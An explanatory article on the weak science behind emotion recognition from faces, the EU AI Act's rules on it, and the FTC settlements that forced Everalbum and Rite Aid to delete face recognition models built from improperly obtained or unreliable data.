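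The main source for the scientific argument against reading emotions from faces is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a research review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019). They accepted that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance. But angry people often don't scowl, people scowl for many reasons other than anger, and the pattern varies between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation. They concluded that nobody can confidently infer how a person feels from facial movements alone.

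Suppose that the customer is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments at the till, and that angry customers scowl 40% of the time and other customers 10%. That gives 20 scowls from angry customers and 95 from others. A scowling customer is over three times as likely to be angry as the average customer, yet only 17% of scowling customers are angry. Even a network that detects scowls perfectly can do no better using scowls alone. If customers in another country scowl more when they concentrate, that share falls further and nobody notices.

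Defenders can accept nearly all of this. McStay and Bakir write that Alan Cowen, the emotion scientist who leads Hume AI, acknowledges the limits of inferring inner states from outward signals but continues to do it, in their view with more precision and credibility than others. There is a reasonable argument for his position. The scowl in the example did carry information, and a doctor doesn't ignore a symptom because several illnesses cause it. Voice, words and circumstances might raise the 17% to a useful level.

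It is hard to tell whether a classifier has improved, because checking requires a gold standard for emotion and researchers disagree about what an emotion is. *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* sorts researchers' models of emotion into groups that treat it as a felt state, as an evaluative signal tied to how people perceive social cues, or as a motivating drive. Someone who favours felt states would check a classifier against what people report about themselves, while someone who favours drives would check it against what people do next. The same paper observes that computer scientists mostly understand emotion through measurable signals such as facial expression or gait. If a classifier reads faces and its labels also come from people looking at faces, developers are comparing two readings of the face, with no independent measure of the emotion.

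A more modest classifier, which predicts only whether most viewers would say "this person looks angry", avoids the problem because its developers can get a gold standard by asking viewers. The seller must then describe it as predicting viewers' judgments, and an employer who treats its outputs as facts about how staff feel is using it for a different task.

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It does not count detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, as emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. The Act treats pain and tiredness as physical states, so a system that detects a drowsy pilot is also outside the definition. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical and safety reasons. Elsewhere, emotion recognition from faces, voices and other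 biometric data is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk and requires anyone who uses it to inform the people exposed to it.

Doubts about the science can't fully explain this pattern, because a network that can't recognise anger in an office won't recognise it in a shop either, yet the Act allows its use in shops. The Act's recitals cite both the weak scientific basis and the imbalance of power between employers and staff or schools and pupils. The ban is partly a judgement about purposes, so a more accurate classifier would still be illegal in a classroom.

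### When the photos should not have been there

Improving a face classifier usually takes more faces, and collecting them can raise a problem of consent. After the 2018 audit, IBM built a collection called Diversity in Faces from openly licensed Flickr photos. The people pictured had no chance to agree to this use.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dealt with a clearer case in January 2021. Everalbum ran a free photo-storage app called Ever, which grouped users' pictures by the faces in them. According to the complaint, the company told users it would not apply face recognition unless they switched it on, but for most of them it was on by default and they could not switch it off. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it combined millions of faces from users' photos with public collections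 and used them to train the face recognition technology it sold to other businesses.

The settlement, which became final in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete:

- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts;
- the face embeddings (templates) of users who had not given express consent;
- any face recognition models or algorithms developed with users' photos or videos.

Deleting only the photos would have let Everalbum keep what it had gained from them, because the network would have given exactly the same answers afterward. Everalbum's business customers had received only the technology, not the photos. JD Supra quotes one commissioner's objection that the company had improved its technology by "allegedly baiting consumers" into using a free app.

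Retraining on the same photos would have repeated the wrong, since the fault lay in where the data came from, not in how well the network had learned. Fine-tuning on properly obtained photos would not have removed it either, because fine-tuning starts from the old weights. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, says the deletion covered models developed "in any part" with the biometric data, so mixing in public collections gave no protection. The same reasoning casts doubt on some less drastic ways to replace a network. If a developer trains a new model to copy the old one's correct answers, or to produce templates that fit the old one's final layer, the new model also derives partly from the forbidden photos.

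The order required Everalbum to discard the existing weights but allowed it to train a new face recognition model if it first got users' express consent. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* notes that Paravision, the face recognition business that grew out of the app, had also settled a class action over the same photos in February 2021.

How much work such an order creates for a developer depends heavily on the developer's records. Suppose the shop's supplier trained its classifier on 10,000 photos and learns that it had no right to 300 of them. If it knows which 300, it can delete them, discard the network and train a new one on the other 9,700, with little loss of accuracy. If it doesn't know, it can't show that any of the photos are safe to use, and it may have to collect all 10,000 again.

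### A five-year ban for Rite Aid

The FTC's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, went further. According to the complaint, the company used face recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. It worked with two contractors to build a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them low-quality ones from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. When the software reported a match, staff followed customers around, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

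The system produced thousands of false matches. It matched some customers to people Rite Aid had added to the database because of events thousands of miles away. False matches were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. The FTC also alleged that the company had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or tracked the rate of false matches afterwards.

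Rite Aid's settlement with the FTC bars the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid must also delete the images it collected and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* specifies that the ban applies to both physical and online shops.

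Training a better network on the same data would not have fixed most of these faults. The data would still have included blurred pictures of suspects, and the label "person of interest" meant only that the company believed someone had done something wrong or tried to. Rite Aid had no record of which matches were false, so it had no correct answers to train on and could not tell whether a new version was better. A new model also would not have changed how employees treated customers after a false alarm.

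Unlike Everalbum, Rite Aid was barred from the task as well as the model, though only for surveillance and for a fixed time. The order also covers other automated systems that use biometric information to track customers or flag them as security risks. The company must put safeguards in place before using such a system, and stop using it if it can't control the risks it creates.
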